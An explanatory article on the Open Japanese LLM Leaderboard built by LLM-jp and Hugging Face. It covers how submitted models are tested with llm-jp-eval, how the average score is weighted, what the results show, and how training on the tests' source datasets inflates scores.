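# The Open Japanese LLM Leaderboard of LLM-jp and Hugging Face

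## Who built the leaderboard, and why

The Open Japanese LLM Leaderboard is a public table that ranks language models by their scores on Japanese tasks. It went online on 20 November 2024. It was built by LLM-jp, a research consortium led by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. Anyone may enter an open model, one whose weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output) are free to download. A program then gives the model the test questions, marks the answers and adds the scores to the table. *オープン日本語 LLMリーダーボードの構築と評価結果の分析*, a 2025 paper by Han, Okamoto (岡本) and colleagues, who built the leaderboard, reports more than 300 results in the first few months. Each model gets two results, one with worked examples in the prompt and one without, so this is roughly 150 models.

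### Models, benchmarks and leaderboards

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this by training on a very large amount of text. Large language models (LLMs) can translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code, but one that writes fluent English may still be poor at Japanese.

Researchers test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers and a rule for marking. MAWPS, one of the benchmarks on the Japanese leaderboard, consists of simple arithmetic word problems. According to Hugging Face's launch announcement, *Introduction to the Open Leaderboard for Japanese LLMs* (2024), the names, places and units in the English original were changed to suit Japan.

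A leaderboard runs many models on the same benchmarks and ranks them by score. These rankings are easy to misread. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* recommends comparing models of similar size, because larger models often score higher but usually cost more to run. Contamination can also inflate scores, because a model whose training data contained the test questions can answer them from memory.

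### LLM-jp and the National Institute of Informatics

LLM-jp began in May 2023 as a study group of about 30 researchers in natural language processing. Its founders explained their concerns in the consortium's paper, *LLM-jp* (2024). A few large organisations controlled the field and no longer published how they built their strongest models. Japanese made up just 0.11% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and the founders blamed this for its weaker Japanese. They feared that models trained mostly on English would push Japanese culture into the background, and that if Japan depended wholly on foreign models, its intellectual assets might flow abroad.

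The 0.11% figure comes from a table of word counts. Written Japanese has no spaces between words, so the figure depends on how the counting program divided the text. The true share may have been higher, though still tiny compared with that of English.

The founders responded by building Japanese models themselves and publishing everything, including the models, the training text, the tuning data, and even the discussions and failures. LLM-jp calls this "fully open", a stricter standard than open weights. Sadao Kurohashi (黒橋, 2026), the institute's director-general, notes in his slides *知識基盤の構築* that companies that release weights commonly keep the training data and the recipe to themselves, and that a scientist learns almost nothing from such a release about why a model behaves as it does. The leaderboard applies the looser standard, requiring open weights but allowing a model's makers to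 keep their data private.

LLM-jp released its first model, with 13 billion parameters, in October 2023, and its newest family, LLM-jp-4, in April 2026. Its membership grew from 30 people to more than 1,500 by June 2024. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* (2026) gives a figure of over 2,600 for 31 March 2026, and NII's poster *生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発* gives over 2,700 for the following day, so the counts are evidently rough. They also include people who only follow the monthly meetings. LLM-jp's member list includes dozens of universities, several national laboratories and many companies, among them Hugging Face, its outside partner on the leaderboard.

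The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute shared by Japan's universities, organises LLM-jp. On 1 April 2024 it opened its own centre for this work, the Research and Development Center for Large Language Models (LLMC). According to NII's *Research and Development Center for Large Language Models Established* (2024), the centre carries out an education ministry project on the transparency and reliability of generative AI. Its duties include building models for research and preparing benchmarks to assess them.

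LLM-jp therefore tests its own models on a leaderboard it helped build. The launch announcement highlighted one of them, llm-jp-3-13b-instruct, as performing about as well as closed commercial models. This is a conflict of interest, though a fairly mild one as long as rivals can rerun the tests.

### Who did what

The consortium is large, but the core team was small. The citation on the leaderboard's "About" page lists eight people. The first is Yusuke Miyao, a professor at the University of Tokyo who leads LLM-jp's working group on evaluation and tuning. Namgi Han, also at the university, is the lead author of the builders' paper. Two others on the list, Takumi Okamoto and Shigeki Ishida, held posts at both the Institute of Science Tokyo and LLMC.

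LLM-jp's evaluation team compiled the leaderboard's test sets. It wrote some from scratch with linguists and human annotators, and machine-translated others before adjusting them to Japanese. The team also maintains llm-jp-eval, the open-source program that runs the tests.

The leaderboard runs as a page on Hugging Face's website, using a template that the company's staff had already written. The launch announcement thanks two staff members, Clémentine Fourrier and Toshihiro Hayashi, for helping to adapt the template to the Japanese project. Fourrier was well suited to this work because she maintained the company's English leaderboard, as the hosts of the Latent Space podcast mentioned when they interviewed her.

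LLM-jp credits its "open-source contributors" with building the leaderboard, but it is hard to tell how many of them were volunteers. An early snapshot of LLM-jp's public code, *open-japanese-llm-leaderboard*, shows 32 contributors and 921 recorded changes. Some of the files, including a Hugging Face logo, were already more than a year old, so the contributor count probably includes people who worked on the template but never on the Japanese version.

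The computing power comes from mdx, a cloud platform for academic research run by eleven national organisations: nine universities, NII, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. LLM-jp had trained its first models on mdx, because the platform had just begun official operation and had spare graphics processors when the consortium started in May 2023. In its launch notice, *Announcement of Open Japanese LLM Leaderboard*, LLM-jp says that Hugging Face's hosting service deploys each submitted model and mdx computes the scores. Han and colleagues, writing a few months later, mention only mdx. In either case, public institutions bear much of the cost of testing, and people who submit models need no hardware of their own.

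### The gap the founders saw

According to the opening of the launch announcement, models were getting steadily better at English and there were good ways to measure that, but it was hard to know how well the same models did in other widely spoken languages. Japanese benchmarks were already scarce when LLM-jp began work on its first model. It found only a limited number, such as JGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

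Han and colleagues make a narrower and more convincing complaint. They write that there were leaderboards abroad with public code, to which anyone could submit a model, while Japan had few leaderboards and even fewer open ones. One Japanese leaderboard accompanied an adaptation of a widely used testing program but did not keep up with new models. Another, the Nejumi leaderboard of the company Weights & Biases, covered new models but kept part of its test data private. Private test data has a benefit, since it is hard to train a model on questions that nobody outside can see. A Japanese user in 2024 could therefore already look up how well-known models compared, but could not enter their own model and inspect every step of the scoring.

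### Why Japanese needs tests of its own

The announcement also gives a linguistic reason, starting with the writing system. Japanese mixes three sets of characters. Kanji, which came from China, carry much of the meaning. Hiragana spell out grammatical endings and many native words by sound, and katakana do the same for most foreign borrowings. Japanese text also uses Latin letters and Arabic numerals. The phrase AIモデルを3つ比べる, "compare three AI models", contains all five types of character.

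Written Japanese also has no spaces between words, which is the greater difficulty for a language model. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words produced by a component called a tokenizer. In English, spaces show the tokenizer where most words end. In Japanese, it has to find the boundaries without them, and the same characters can often be cut in more than one way. For example, 東京都 ("Tokyo Metropolis") should be divided into 東京 (Tokyo) and 都 (metropolis), but it could also be cut into 東 (east) and 京都 (Kyoto).

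LLM-jp had faced the problem of tokenizing Japanese when building its own models. A tokenizer learns its vocabulary from strings that recur in its training text, and in Japanese web pages these include whole phrases from browser menus and site boilerplate. To keep such strings out, the team first split the Japanese text into words with MeCab, a dictionary-based program, and trained the tokenizer on the result. The finished tokenizer works on ordinary text without that step. For the first model, the team combined 30,000 Japanese tokens, 20,000 English tokens and 10,000 tokens for computer code, which came to about 50,000 after it removed duplicates. A tokenizer with far fewer Japanese tokens tends to break Japanese text into single characters or smaller pieces, so the model needs more steps to process the same sentence.

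The Japanese writing system may matter less in practice than the announcement's long passage on scripts and emoticons suggests. The announcement also reports that the best early scores went to models with designs from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, none of them Japanese companies, so the writing system clearly doesn't prevent foreign designs from doing well. But a model's English score is a poor guide to its Japanese, both because the writing system differs and because Japanese tests can require different knowledge. When researchers translated MMLU, a large set of exam questions in English, they adjusted it to cover Japanese civics, geography and idioms, which a model may know little about even if it handles the script well.

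### The English leaderboard behind it

Hugging Face started its Open LLM Leaderboard for English in 2023, after one of its teams wanted to compare several published models and found the task nearly impossible. Developers reported scores without the code to reproduce them and often chose test conditions that favored their own models. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the team decided to run every model itself, with the same questions in the same order. Users submitted models to a queue, and the company tested them using spare computing time on its science cluster.

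More than two million people visited it in ten months, and within about a year Hugging Face had tested over 7,500 models. Han and colleagues single out the feature they wanted for Japan, which let users help choose the models to be tested. South Korean developers had already adopted the format for Korean.

The popularity of Hugging Face's earlier leaderboard also caused problems that the founders of the Japanese one could have foreseen. Hugging Face found that the community made little use of many of the models it had tested. Some of the models near the top were experiments made through more than twenty successive rounds of tuning and merging. Models had begun to match human scores on several of the tests, and some had evidently trained on test questions or close copies. In June 2024 the company replaced all the tests with six harder ones. One of the tests it dropped was MMLU, which it by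 then considered too easy and weakened by faulty questions. Five months later the Japanese leaderboard opened with both MMLU and its Japanese adaptation. The shortage of Japanese material may explain why the leaderboard included the adaptation, but it does little to explain why it included the English original.

The English leaderboard has since closed. On 14 March 2025, less than four months after the Japanese launch, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that it was "completed, retired, dead", and recommended a range of leaderboards that other groups maintain. burtenshaw argued that spreading the work was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. One user replied angrily that people who train their own models now had nowhere to compare them with others. Hugging Face's evaluation team now lists the leaderboard among the archived projects on its *OpenEvals*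 page, with a final count of more than 11,000 models.

In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced a replacement of sorts, Community Evals. Each benchmark can host its own leaderboard, which automatically gathers scores from the pages where developers publish their models, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). This costs less than testing everything centrally, but it moves away from the original idea that one operator should run every model under identical conditions. The Japanese leaderboard kept to that idea for longer than its parent did. In November 2025 Miyao was still presenting it, in *Assessing the Japanese Language Understanding Capabilities of LLMs*, as a public platform to which any user can submit a model.

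### What the founders hoped for

At the launch, LLM-jp and Hugging Face said they wanted to "foster transparency in research" and encourage open-source model development. They hoped researchers in Japan and abroad would use the leaderboard to collaborate. Han and colleagues add that it should measure performance fairly and deal with the particular difficulties of Japanese. Miyao's presentation also refers to "transparent and reproducible benchmarking".

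The launch announcement is not evidence that these aims were met, but they are definite enough to check. For the leaderboard to be transparent, outsiders must be able to see the questions, the marking code and the results. Reproducibility is a stricter demand, since a stranger who runs the same program on the same model should get the same score; the "About" page refers anyone who wants to try to the instructions for llm-jp-eval. Development is open if people outside the founding group submit models and help improve the leaderboard itself. Four months after the launch, Han and colleagues still listed a better way for users to help improve the leaderboard as future work.

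## How a submitted model is tested and scored

Submitters enter the model's name on the leaderboard's "Submit here!" page. The model's weights must be public. According to the leaderboard's code, Hugging Face's standard loading functions must also be able to open the model and its tokenizer without human help. The leaderboard does not accept models that need extra code from their makers, because testing them would mean running a stranger's code. Submitters should also check that the model has an open licence, fill in its description page and convert the weights to safetensors, a newer file format that loads faster and more safely.

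At launch the size limit was 70 billion parameters, though the builders said they were working on support for larger models. The limit ruled out the largest model in LLM-jp's own LLM-jp-3 series. That model has 172 billion parameters, according to *日本語大規模言語モデルの事前訓練過程における下流タスク性能の網羅的な分析*, a 2025 study by Nishida (西田), Oda (小田) and colleagues of how the series learned during training.

### The queue and the test run

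Each submission becomes a small text file in a public queue. One file in LLM-jp's *leaderboard-requests*, for a 70-billion-parameter model from the Japanese company rinna, dates from 14 November 2024, six days before the launch, so the builders evidently began filling the table before it opened. The change log at Hugging Face lists a check against duplicate submissions and support for gated models, which users can download only once the makers grant access. LLM-jp later barred users from resubmitting a model that had failed, so anyone who skips the loading test may not get a second try.

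According to Han and colleagues' 2025 paper, the mdx platform then picks up the request and runs the model with vLLM, an open-source engine that uses memory efficiently. After llm-jp-eval scores the answers, the system writes the scores to one database and the logs to another, and the leaderboard's web page fetches the scores. The launch documents differ on three details, and the 2025 paper is probably right about all of them.

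Accounts differ on whether Hugging Face's hosting service, Inference Endpoints, helps run the models. Hugging Face and LLM-jp give it a role in their launch posts, but Han and colleagues do not. The names of the log files support Han and colleagues. In LLM-jp's *leaderboard-results*, the files for Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are named with the model, the word "vllm", a date and a time. The llm-jp-eval instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms's catalogue of open-source software, show the same pattern for the output of LLM-jp's own vLLM script, which loads a model on the user's own machine and needs no outside host. Inference Endpoints may have been the original plan, but the files show no sign of it.

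Hugging Face's post also gives the version of llm-jp-eval as 1.14.1, which is almost certainly a typing error for 1.4.1, the version Han and colleagues give. The current version in June 2024 was 1.3.0, according to *LLM-jp*, and Ecosyste.ms later counted only ten releases in total.

The post mentions only 4-shot testing, in which the prompt contains four worked examples. Every model also gets a 0-shot run, without examples, as is clear from the 288 results for the 144 models that Han and colleagues analysed. The Qwen model likewise has two log files, of 166 and 89.5 megabytes, made about two hours apart. The larger is probably from the 4-shot run, because the examples make every prompt longer.

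The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 100. According to its change log on Hugging Face, the developers added the number of examples beside each model's name and a filter for the vLLM version. These details help people reproduce a score, because a different setting can change the output. The site also has a scatter plot of scores against model size and a radar chart of each model's strengths and weaknesses by category.

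### Every task becomes a writing task

llm-jp-eval downloads published datasets, turns each question into a prompt, lets the model continue the text and compares the continuation with a reference answer. It does this for every task, including those that researchers designed for other kinds of program. Han, Ueda (植田) and colleagues (2024), in *llm-jp-eval*, present this as the main difference between their tool and existing benchmarks.

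Their example is a question about time, of the kind found in the dataset Jamp. The task is to work out how a premise and a hypothesis are related. The premise is that Zoe has been publishing in a magazine since August and that it is now October. The hypothesis is that she was publishing in the magazine in September. The hypothesis follows from the premise, so the correct label is "entailment".

The prompt begins with a general request, in Japanese, for a suitable response. The next instruction is to answer with only one of three English words. "Entailment" is for a hypothesis that follows from the order of events, "contradiction" is for one that cannot be true together with the premise, and "neutral" is for everything else. The premise and the hypothesis come next, followed by an empty space where the model writes its response. The model gets the point only if it writes "entailment".

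A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so some other evaluation tools compare the probabilities of the permitted labels and take the highest as the answer, without having the model generate any text. Han and colleagues illustrate this method and llm-jp-eval's in their conference slides, using a premise about wine glasses standing on a table and the hypothesis that the table is empty. With label scoring, "contradiction" gets 0.97, "neutral" 0.02 and "entailment" 0.01, so the answer is "contradiction". With llm-jp-eval, the model has to generate the word "contradiction" and then stop.

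The JP Language Model Evaluation Harness, an older Japanese testing program, uses label probabilities for some of its tasks. Han, Ueda and colleagues consider this a limitation because the score does not come purely from what the model writes. According to slides about the program on Speaker Deck, the developers also wanted one general method for all tasks instead of separate scoring for classification and generation.

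It makes sense to test what a model writes, since that is what users get. Label scoring does not detect when a model rates the right label above the other two but is still likely to begin its reply with something else. Its advantage is that the result is always one of the permitted answers, so a model cannot lose points for its wording.

### Right answers that score zero

A model can lose points in that way with llm-jp-eval. Leonard Lin, a developer of the Japanese Shisa models, examined earlier versions of the program as run by the Nejumi leaderboard. In *Evaling llm-jp-eval (evals are hard)* (2024), Lin describes giving a Shisa model the program's questions in the chat format it was trained on. The model did much worse than with the standard prompt because it tended to answer in Japanese where an English label was required.

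Lin also looked at Qarasu-14B, which had the best score of any open Japanese model on a conversation test but only 0.1437 on llm-jp-eval. It too answered inference questions in Japanese. It was poor at arithmetic, and even its correct answers scored zero because the program accepted only a bare number. Lin concluded that for many models the score reflected formatting as much as performance.

LLM-jp's own results also show that training a model to be more useful in conversation can lower its score. On version 1.3.0 of the program, the consortium's second 13-billion-parameter base model scored 0.405, while three instruction-tuned versions of it scored between 0.383 and 0.388. The consortium attributed the lower scores to the tuning data, which called for long answers, while many of the tests required short ones.

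The program's approach is defensible because the prompt is explicit about the format, and following instructions is a skill worth measuring. The worked examples in a 4-shot run also show the model what an answer should look like. Nishida and colleagues tested how much this helps by tracking LLM-jp-3 base models through their training, always with four examples. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the share of answers in the permitted format rose sharply to 100% after the models had read between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. At that point they scored about as well as a program that always gives the most frequent answer from the examples. Only the larger models improved further, much later in training.

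If a fully trained base model gets four examples and still scores low on these multiple-choice tests, it probably lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. The study did not cover instruction-tuned models or 0-shot runs, where Lin's objection is stronger.

Hugging Face's launch post promised an "out-of-choice rate" for tasks with a fixed list of answers. The rate would measure how often a model's reply is not on the list, so readers could distinguish a model that chooses the wrong label from one that writes a sentence. This would be only a partial remedy, because the reply would still score zero and the rate would not help with arithmetic, which has no such list. The column definitions in the leaderboard's code do not include the rate.

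Lin suggested more thorough changes, such as using each model's own chat format and scoring label probabilities, or asking another language model to grade the replies. Han, Ueda and colleagues had already cautioned that a language model's grade may depend on how long an answer is, or on how closely the tested model resembles the grader.

### The twelve categories

The table below lists the tests that came with version 1.4.1 of llm-jp-eval. According to slides from NII (2025), a second version of the leaderboard was in preparation by late 2025.

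| Category | What the model has to do | Datasets | Metric that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (NLI) | Decide how two sentences are related | Jamp, JaNLI, JNLI, JSeM, JSICK | Exact match |
| Question answering (QA) | Answer a question in its own words | JEMHopQA, NIILC, JAQKET | Character F1 |
| Reading comprehension (RC) | Find the answer in a passage | JSQuAD | Character F1 |
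| Multiple choice (MC) | Choose the option that fits common sense or everyday morality | JCommonsenseQA, JCommonsenseMorality, KUCI | Exact match |
| Entity linking (EL) | Find the entities in a financial text and label the sentiment towards each | chABSA | Set F1 |
| Fundamental analysis (FA) | Work out pronunciation, names and grammar in five separate tasks | Wikipedia Annotated Corpus | Set F1; character F1 for pronunciation |
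| Mathematical reasoning (MR) | Solve arithmetic word problems | MAWPS (MGSM listed but not run) | Exact match |
| Machine translation (MT) | Translate between Japanese and English in both directions | ALT, WikiCorpus | COMET |
| Semantic textual similarity (STS) | Rate how close two sentences are in meaning | JSTS | Pearson and Spearman correlation; not in AVG |
| Human examination (HE) | Answer four-option exam questions | MMLU, JMMLU | Exact match |
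| Summarization (SUM) | Summarise a BBC news article | XL-Sum | ROUGE-2; 0-shot only |
| Code generation (CG) | Write a short Python program | MBPP (Japanese version) | Whether the code runs correctly; 0-shot only |

Exact match gives one point for an identical answer and nothing for any other. Character F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the answer's characters that also appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's characters that appear in the answer:

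F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis) and the model writes 東京 (Tokyo), both characters of the answer are right, so precision is 1. The answer contains two of the reference's three characters, so recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. Set F1 applies the same formula to a list of items, such as the names in a text.

A text can have many good translations or summaries. The leaderboard scores translations with COMET, a neural network that estimates their quality, and summaries with ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences they share with a reference summary. It also shows other metrics, including a style check for Python code, but these do not count towards the average.

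The average excludes the similarity category because its score is a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. Summarization and code have no 4-shot runs because four worked examples would make the prompts too long. XL-Sum, the summarization dataset, also has a non-commercial licence, so llm-jp-eval skips it unless the user agrees to the terms. Anyone who tries to reproduce a leaderboard score with the default settings will therefore be missing the summarization category.

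The "About" page lists MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, but Han and colleagues report that llm-jp-eval could not yet run it in early 2025, so the mathematics score came from MAWPS alone. Nishida and colleagues found that JAQKET, a set of quiz questions, was also missing from version 1.4.1. Han and colleagues do not report that JAQKET was missing, and the leaderboard's code has a column for it, so it is unclear whether the question-answering score came from two datasets or three.

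### How the average works

In the 2024 paper, Han, Ueda and colleagues average the datasets within each category and then average the categories with equal weight. Seven categories counted at the time. For the model Mistral-7B, the calculation is:

(0.404 + 0.355 + 0.858 + 0.747 + 0.408 + 0.216 + 0.656) / 7 = 3.644 / 7 = 0.521

A plain average over the twelve datasets in those categories would give only 0.468, because the model was weak at inference, which accounts for five of the twelve.

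The rule still applied in version 1.3.0, which had nine categories. The category scores of LLM-jp's smallest model add up to 2.421, and dividing by nine gives its published average of 0.269.

The leaderboard's own rule is harder to confirm because its code reads a finished AVG from the results file rather than calculating it. The "About" page states only that AVG includes the datasets marked with a star, which fits either method. But llm-jp-eval produces the scores, and both earlier versions averaged by category, so the leaderboard very probably does too.

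If AVG weights categories equally, each of the eleven categories in a 0-shot run counts for 1/11 of the total. Reading comprehension, entity linking, mathematics, code and summarization each depend on a single dataset, so those five datasets make up 5/11 of AVG. Each of the five inference datasets counts for 1/55. A gain of ten points on MAWPS therefore raises AVG by 0.91 points, while the same gain on Jamp raises it by 0.18. Sentiment in financial reports counts five times as much as reasoning about time, which is hard to justify. The weights seem to reflect how many datasets were available for each skill more than any judgment about its importance.

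The categories also have different baseline scores. Random guessing earns about 25 points on a four-option exam and almost none in arithmetic. In translation, Nishida and colleagues' models scored about 0.3 on COMET, or 30 points on the leaderboard's scale, near the start of training. An AVG of 50 therefore does not mean a model got half the questions right.

The 4-shot runs have no scores for summarization or code, and the leaderboard's documents do not explain how AVG treats the missing scores. The best clue is a footnote by Nishida and colleagues, who used the same version of llm-jp-eval with four examples. Their overall average included summarization, on which nearly every model scored close to zero, even though they had left it out of their analysis.

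The effect could be large. A model that scores 60 in each of the other nine categories would have an AVG of 60 if the program ignores the missing categories, 54 if it counts summarization as zero, and about 49 if it counts both as zero. The order of models within the 4-shot results would be the same in each case, as long as the program treats all models alike. But a model's 4-shot AVG may not be comparable with its 0-shot AVG, and a ranking that mixes the two could put models in the wrong order.

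## What the scores show, and where they mislead

By 3 January 2025, six weeks after the launch, the leaderboard had 288 public results, two for each of 144 models. Han and colleagues looked for patterns in the scores. Fifty of the models had up to 7 billion parameters, 52 had between 7 and 35 billion, only six had between 35 and 60 billion, and 36 had 60 billion or more.

Seventy of the models used Meta's Llama architecture and 42 used Alibaba's Qwen. Another 17 used Mistral's designs, nine used Google's Gemma 2, five used Cohere's designs and one used Microsoft's Phi-3. Han and colleagues conclude that Llama is the mainstream choice for Japanese models. But a model can use the Llama architecture without using any weights Meta trained. LLM-jp, for example, used the architecture for its second 13-billion-parameter model but trained the model from scratch.

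Only 28 entries were plain pretrained models. Another 63 were instruction-tuned, 47 had other further training, and six were merges, which combine the weights of existing models. These are the models people chose to submit in the first weeks, so the proportions may not hold for Japanese models in general.

### What examples and size change

Average scores in entity linking, fundamental analysis, exams, mathematics and reading comprehension were lower without worked examples (0-shot) than with four (4-shot). In multiple choice, translation, inference and question answering, the two sets of scores largely overlapped. Unfamiliar answer formats may explain part of the drop, since entity linking and fundamental analysis require lists in a layout that is hard to guess from an instruction. But format can't explain all of it, because the exam questions only require choosing one of four options.

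Model size affected scores most in entity linking and multiple choice, and least in translation and reading comprehension, where small models already do fairly well. On version 1.3.0 of llm-jp-eval, LLM-jp's 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 0.597 in translation and 0.557 in reading comprehension, but only 0.020 in mathematics.

Larger models did not always score higher. In 2024, Han, Ueda and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenCALM, a family of Japanese models from the company CyberAgent. The inference score rose from 0.269 at 1 billion parameters to 0.368 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.256 at 7 billion. They found similar inconsistency in fundamental analysis and sentence similarity, and left the cause for later work. Chance may explain some of the variation in inference, where guessing among three labels would score about 0.33.

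### One ability or several

Models that did well in one category usually did well in the others. Code generation and summarization correlated least with the other categories, but their correlations still averaged above 0.4.

Han and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then further combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the first combination accounts for most of the variance, a single number captures most of the differences between the models.

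Here the first component accounted for more than 70% of the variance. Every category except summarization had a positive weight on it, so Han and colleagues interpret it as general ability in Japanese. Exams and mathematics had high weights on this component alone. The second component mostly reflected code generation, which had a weight of 0.9.

The builders conclude that their leaderboard probably does not test enough different sides of a model, because its categories correlate so strongly. They call for better tasks and methods, and for measures that go beyond existing datasets. But the strong correlations also make the odd weighting of AVG less damaging. If scores in most categories rise and fall together, changing the weights will seldom move a strong model below a weak one, though it can still reorder models with similar scores.

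The analysis probably overstates how alike the categories are. It covers models from under 3 billion parameters to over 60 billion, and the smallest ones tend to do badly at nearly everything, which raises every correlation. Han and colleagues also pooled the 0-shot and 4-shot results. Scores in five categories drop together when the examples are missing, which makes those categories look more closely related than they are. The category scores are therefore still worth checking when choosing between two 13-billion-parameter models.

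The leaderboard does not test some qualities, such as safety, so differences in them would not affect a model's rank. The three instruction-tuned versions of LLM-jp's second 13-billion-parameter model had nearly identical averages on llm-jp-eval, but their safety differed when LLM-jp had three human annotators grade each version's answers to 61 safety-related prompts. A majority of the annotators found violations in 68.9% of one version's answers, 52.5% of another's and 47.5% of the third's.

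### A separate Japanese ability

In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (December 2024), Saito, Mizuki and colleagues tested 35 Japanese, English and multilingual models on 19 benchmarks. Two of the leaderboard's builders, Okamoto and Ishida, were co-authors. The team tested only base models, to see the effect of the original training text without later tuning.

Their first component was again a general ability, which explained 65.2% of the variance. The second explained 15.4% and was specific to Japanese. It depended mainly on translation from English into Japanese and on JEMHopQA and NIILC, two question-answering sets that draw on Japanese Wikipedia. Models trained on a lot of Japanese text did best on it. A third component explained 7.0% and covered arithmetic and code in both languages.

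Knowing about Japan and translating into Japanese form a separate ability, but most other skills carried over from English. Across the 35 models, scores on MMLU and its Japanese version had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation was 0.94 for a pair of arithmetic tests and 0.98 for a pair of coding tests.

Saito and colleagues also estimated how much computation went into training each model on each language, by multiplying its number of parameters by its number of training tokens in that language. The English estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with general ability but only 0.16 with Japanese ability. The Japanese estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with Japanese ability. The components looked much the same when the team repeated the analysis on only the 20 models trained from scratch.

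These are correlations between finished models, which differ in many ways besides their training text. The 2024 results from Han, Ueda and colleagues allow a closer comparison because they include models before and after extra training on Japanese. Question-answering scores rose from 0.346 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to 0.494 for Swallow, a Japanese model built from it, and from 0.355 for Mistral-7B to 0.501 for its Japanese descendant. Inference scores fell slightly in both cases. One would expect this pattern if Japanese text mainly adds knowledge about Japan.

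The builders may have missed this ability in their analysis because the leaderboard has few English tests to compare with the Japanese ones. The leaderboard also averages translation in both directions, although only translation into Japanese was strongly tied to Japanese ability. If AVG weights categories equally and translation into Japanese is half of its category, that half and question answering together make up about 14% of a 0-shot AVG. A model can therefore rank high while knowing little about Japan. The separate JEMHopQA and NIILC columns are a better guide to that knowledge.

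### Two claims from the launch

Hugging Face wrote in its launch post that open Japanese models were "closing the gap" with closed ones on general language tasks. The post does not name a closed model or give any figures. Closed models cannot enter the leaderboard, so the comparison must come from elsewhere.

LLM-jp also runs the same program outside the leaderboard. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B beta2* reports a score of 0.547 on version 1.4.1 of the program for a model far above the leaderboard's size limit. The consortium may have tested closed models in the same way, but readers of the leaderboard could not check the claim.

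Later results show that open Japanese models have caught up with some older closed models on some tasks, which is much less than the launch post implied. In November 2025 Miyao presented informal results on jculture, a new set of questions about Japanese culture. Human graders gave one of LLM-jp's larger models an average of 2.69 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 an average of 2.65. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a Japanese conversation test graded by GPT-5.4, where LLM-jp's newest 32-billion-parameter model got 7.82 out of 10 and GPT-4o got 7.29. GPT-4o was ahead on two other Japanese tests, and GPT-5.4 gave its own answers higher marks than either model's on all three.

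The post also reported, again without figures, that models from Japanese companies and laboratories did better on JCommonsenseMorality, which tests whether a model's choices in ethical dilemmas match Japanese values. Han and colleagues neither confirm nor refute this, because they group this dataset with two others under multiple choice and do not compare developers by country.

The claim is plausible, because Japanese text could teach Japanese values as well as facts. But Saito and colleagues did not use this dataset, and the Japanese common-sense test they used mostly reflected general ability. Another explanation is that Japanese developers may be more likely to tune their models on Japanese research datasets, including the training questions that accompany the leaderboard's tests.

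### Training on the tests' own sources

LLM-jp itself created a training set of this kind, called jaster. Research datasets are usually divided into parts, called splits, for training and testing a system. llm-jp-eval takes its questions from the test splits. LLM-jp made jaster by rewriting the training splits of many of the same datasets as instructions with answers. The first version had 136,605 examples.

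*LLM-jp* contains a clean test of what jaster does. The consortium tuned its first 13-billion-parameter model on two sets of general instructions, and then made another version with the same instructions plus jaster. It scored both on version 1.3.0 of the program:

| Category | Without jaster | With jaster |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.217 | 0.849 |
| Natural language inference | 0.408 | 0.909 |
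| Reading comprehension | 0.727 | 0.924 |
| Question answering | 0.406 | 0.535 |
| Human examination | 0.254 | 0.307 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.146 | 0.168 |
| Fundamental analysis | 0.163 | 0.140 |
| Machine translation | 0.780 | 0.714 |
| Entity linking | 0.378 | 0.276 |
| Average | 0.386 | 0.536 |

Multiple choice and inference account for more than four-fifths of the net gain. The four categories that rose most are the same four that the first release of llm-jp-eval covered. That release came out in the same month as LLM-jp's jaster-tuned model. In the other categories, the model got worse or barely improved.

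It was also poor at conversation. LLM-jp had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to 80 open questions with those of GPT-3.5, and its win rate was only 6.9%. LLM-jp's next models, tuned without jaster and with better instructions, had win rates of 54.7% to 60.9%. LLM-jp thinks dropping jaster was an important reason for the improvement, because training on jaster's short, simple answers had led the earlier model to reply in the same way. The instruction-tuned versions of LLM-jp's second 13-billion-parameter model did better still, with win rates of 65.9% to 71.9%, but their llm-jp-eval averages were below 0.39, well below that of the model with the 6.9% win rate.

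Whether this counts as contamination depends on the definition. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination, where the test questions themselves are in the training data, from "biased overtraining" on the tested tasks. By that definition, training on jaster is overtraining, since LLM-jp strictly separated jaster from the test questions. Under a broader definition that includes closely related questions, it is contamination. Either way, the scores of models trained on jaster do not measure the same thing as the scores of models that were not.

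LLM-jp's rule for its own models is to train only on the training splits and evaluate only on the test splits. It is unclear whether this rule formally applies to outside developers who use llm-jp-eval. Even if it does, a developer can follow it and still gain 15 points, as LLM-jp did.

The leaderboard also can't reliably detect either practice. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that a gain from contamination looks the same in the scores as a real improvement. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as results on withheld variants of the questions, results on new questions written after the training data was collected, or statistical tests of whether a model has seen a particular text. The leaderboard's questions are all public, and Han and colleagues describe no such check in their paper. Of the 144 models they analysed, 110 were fine-tuned or instruction-tuned, and any of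 these could have had jaster in its training data.

Lopsided scores are one sign that a model was trained specifically for some of the tasks. A model that scores 0.909 in inference and 0.168 in mathematics probably was. But the scores won't be lopsided if the model is strong at everything, or if its makers used only a little of the data for those tasks.

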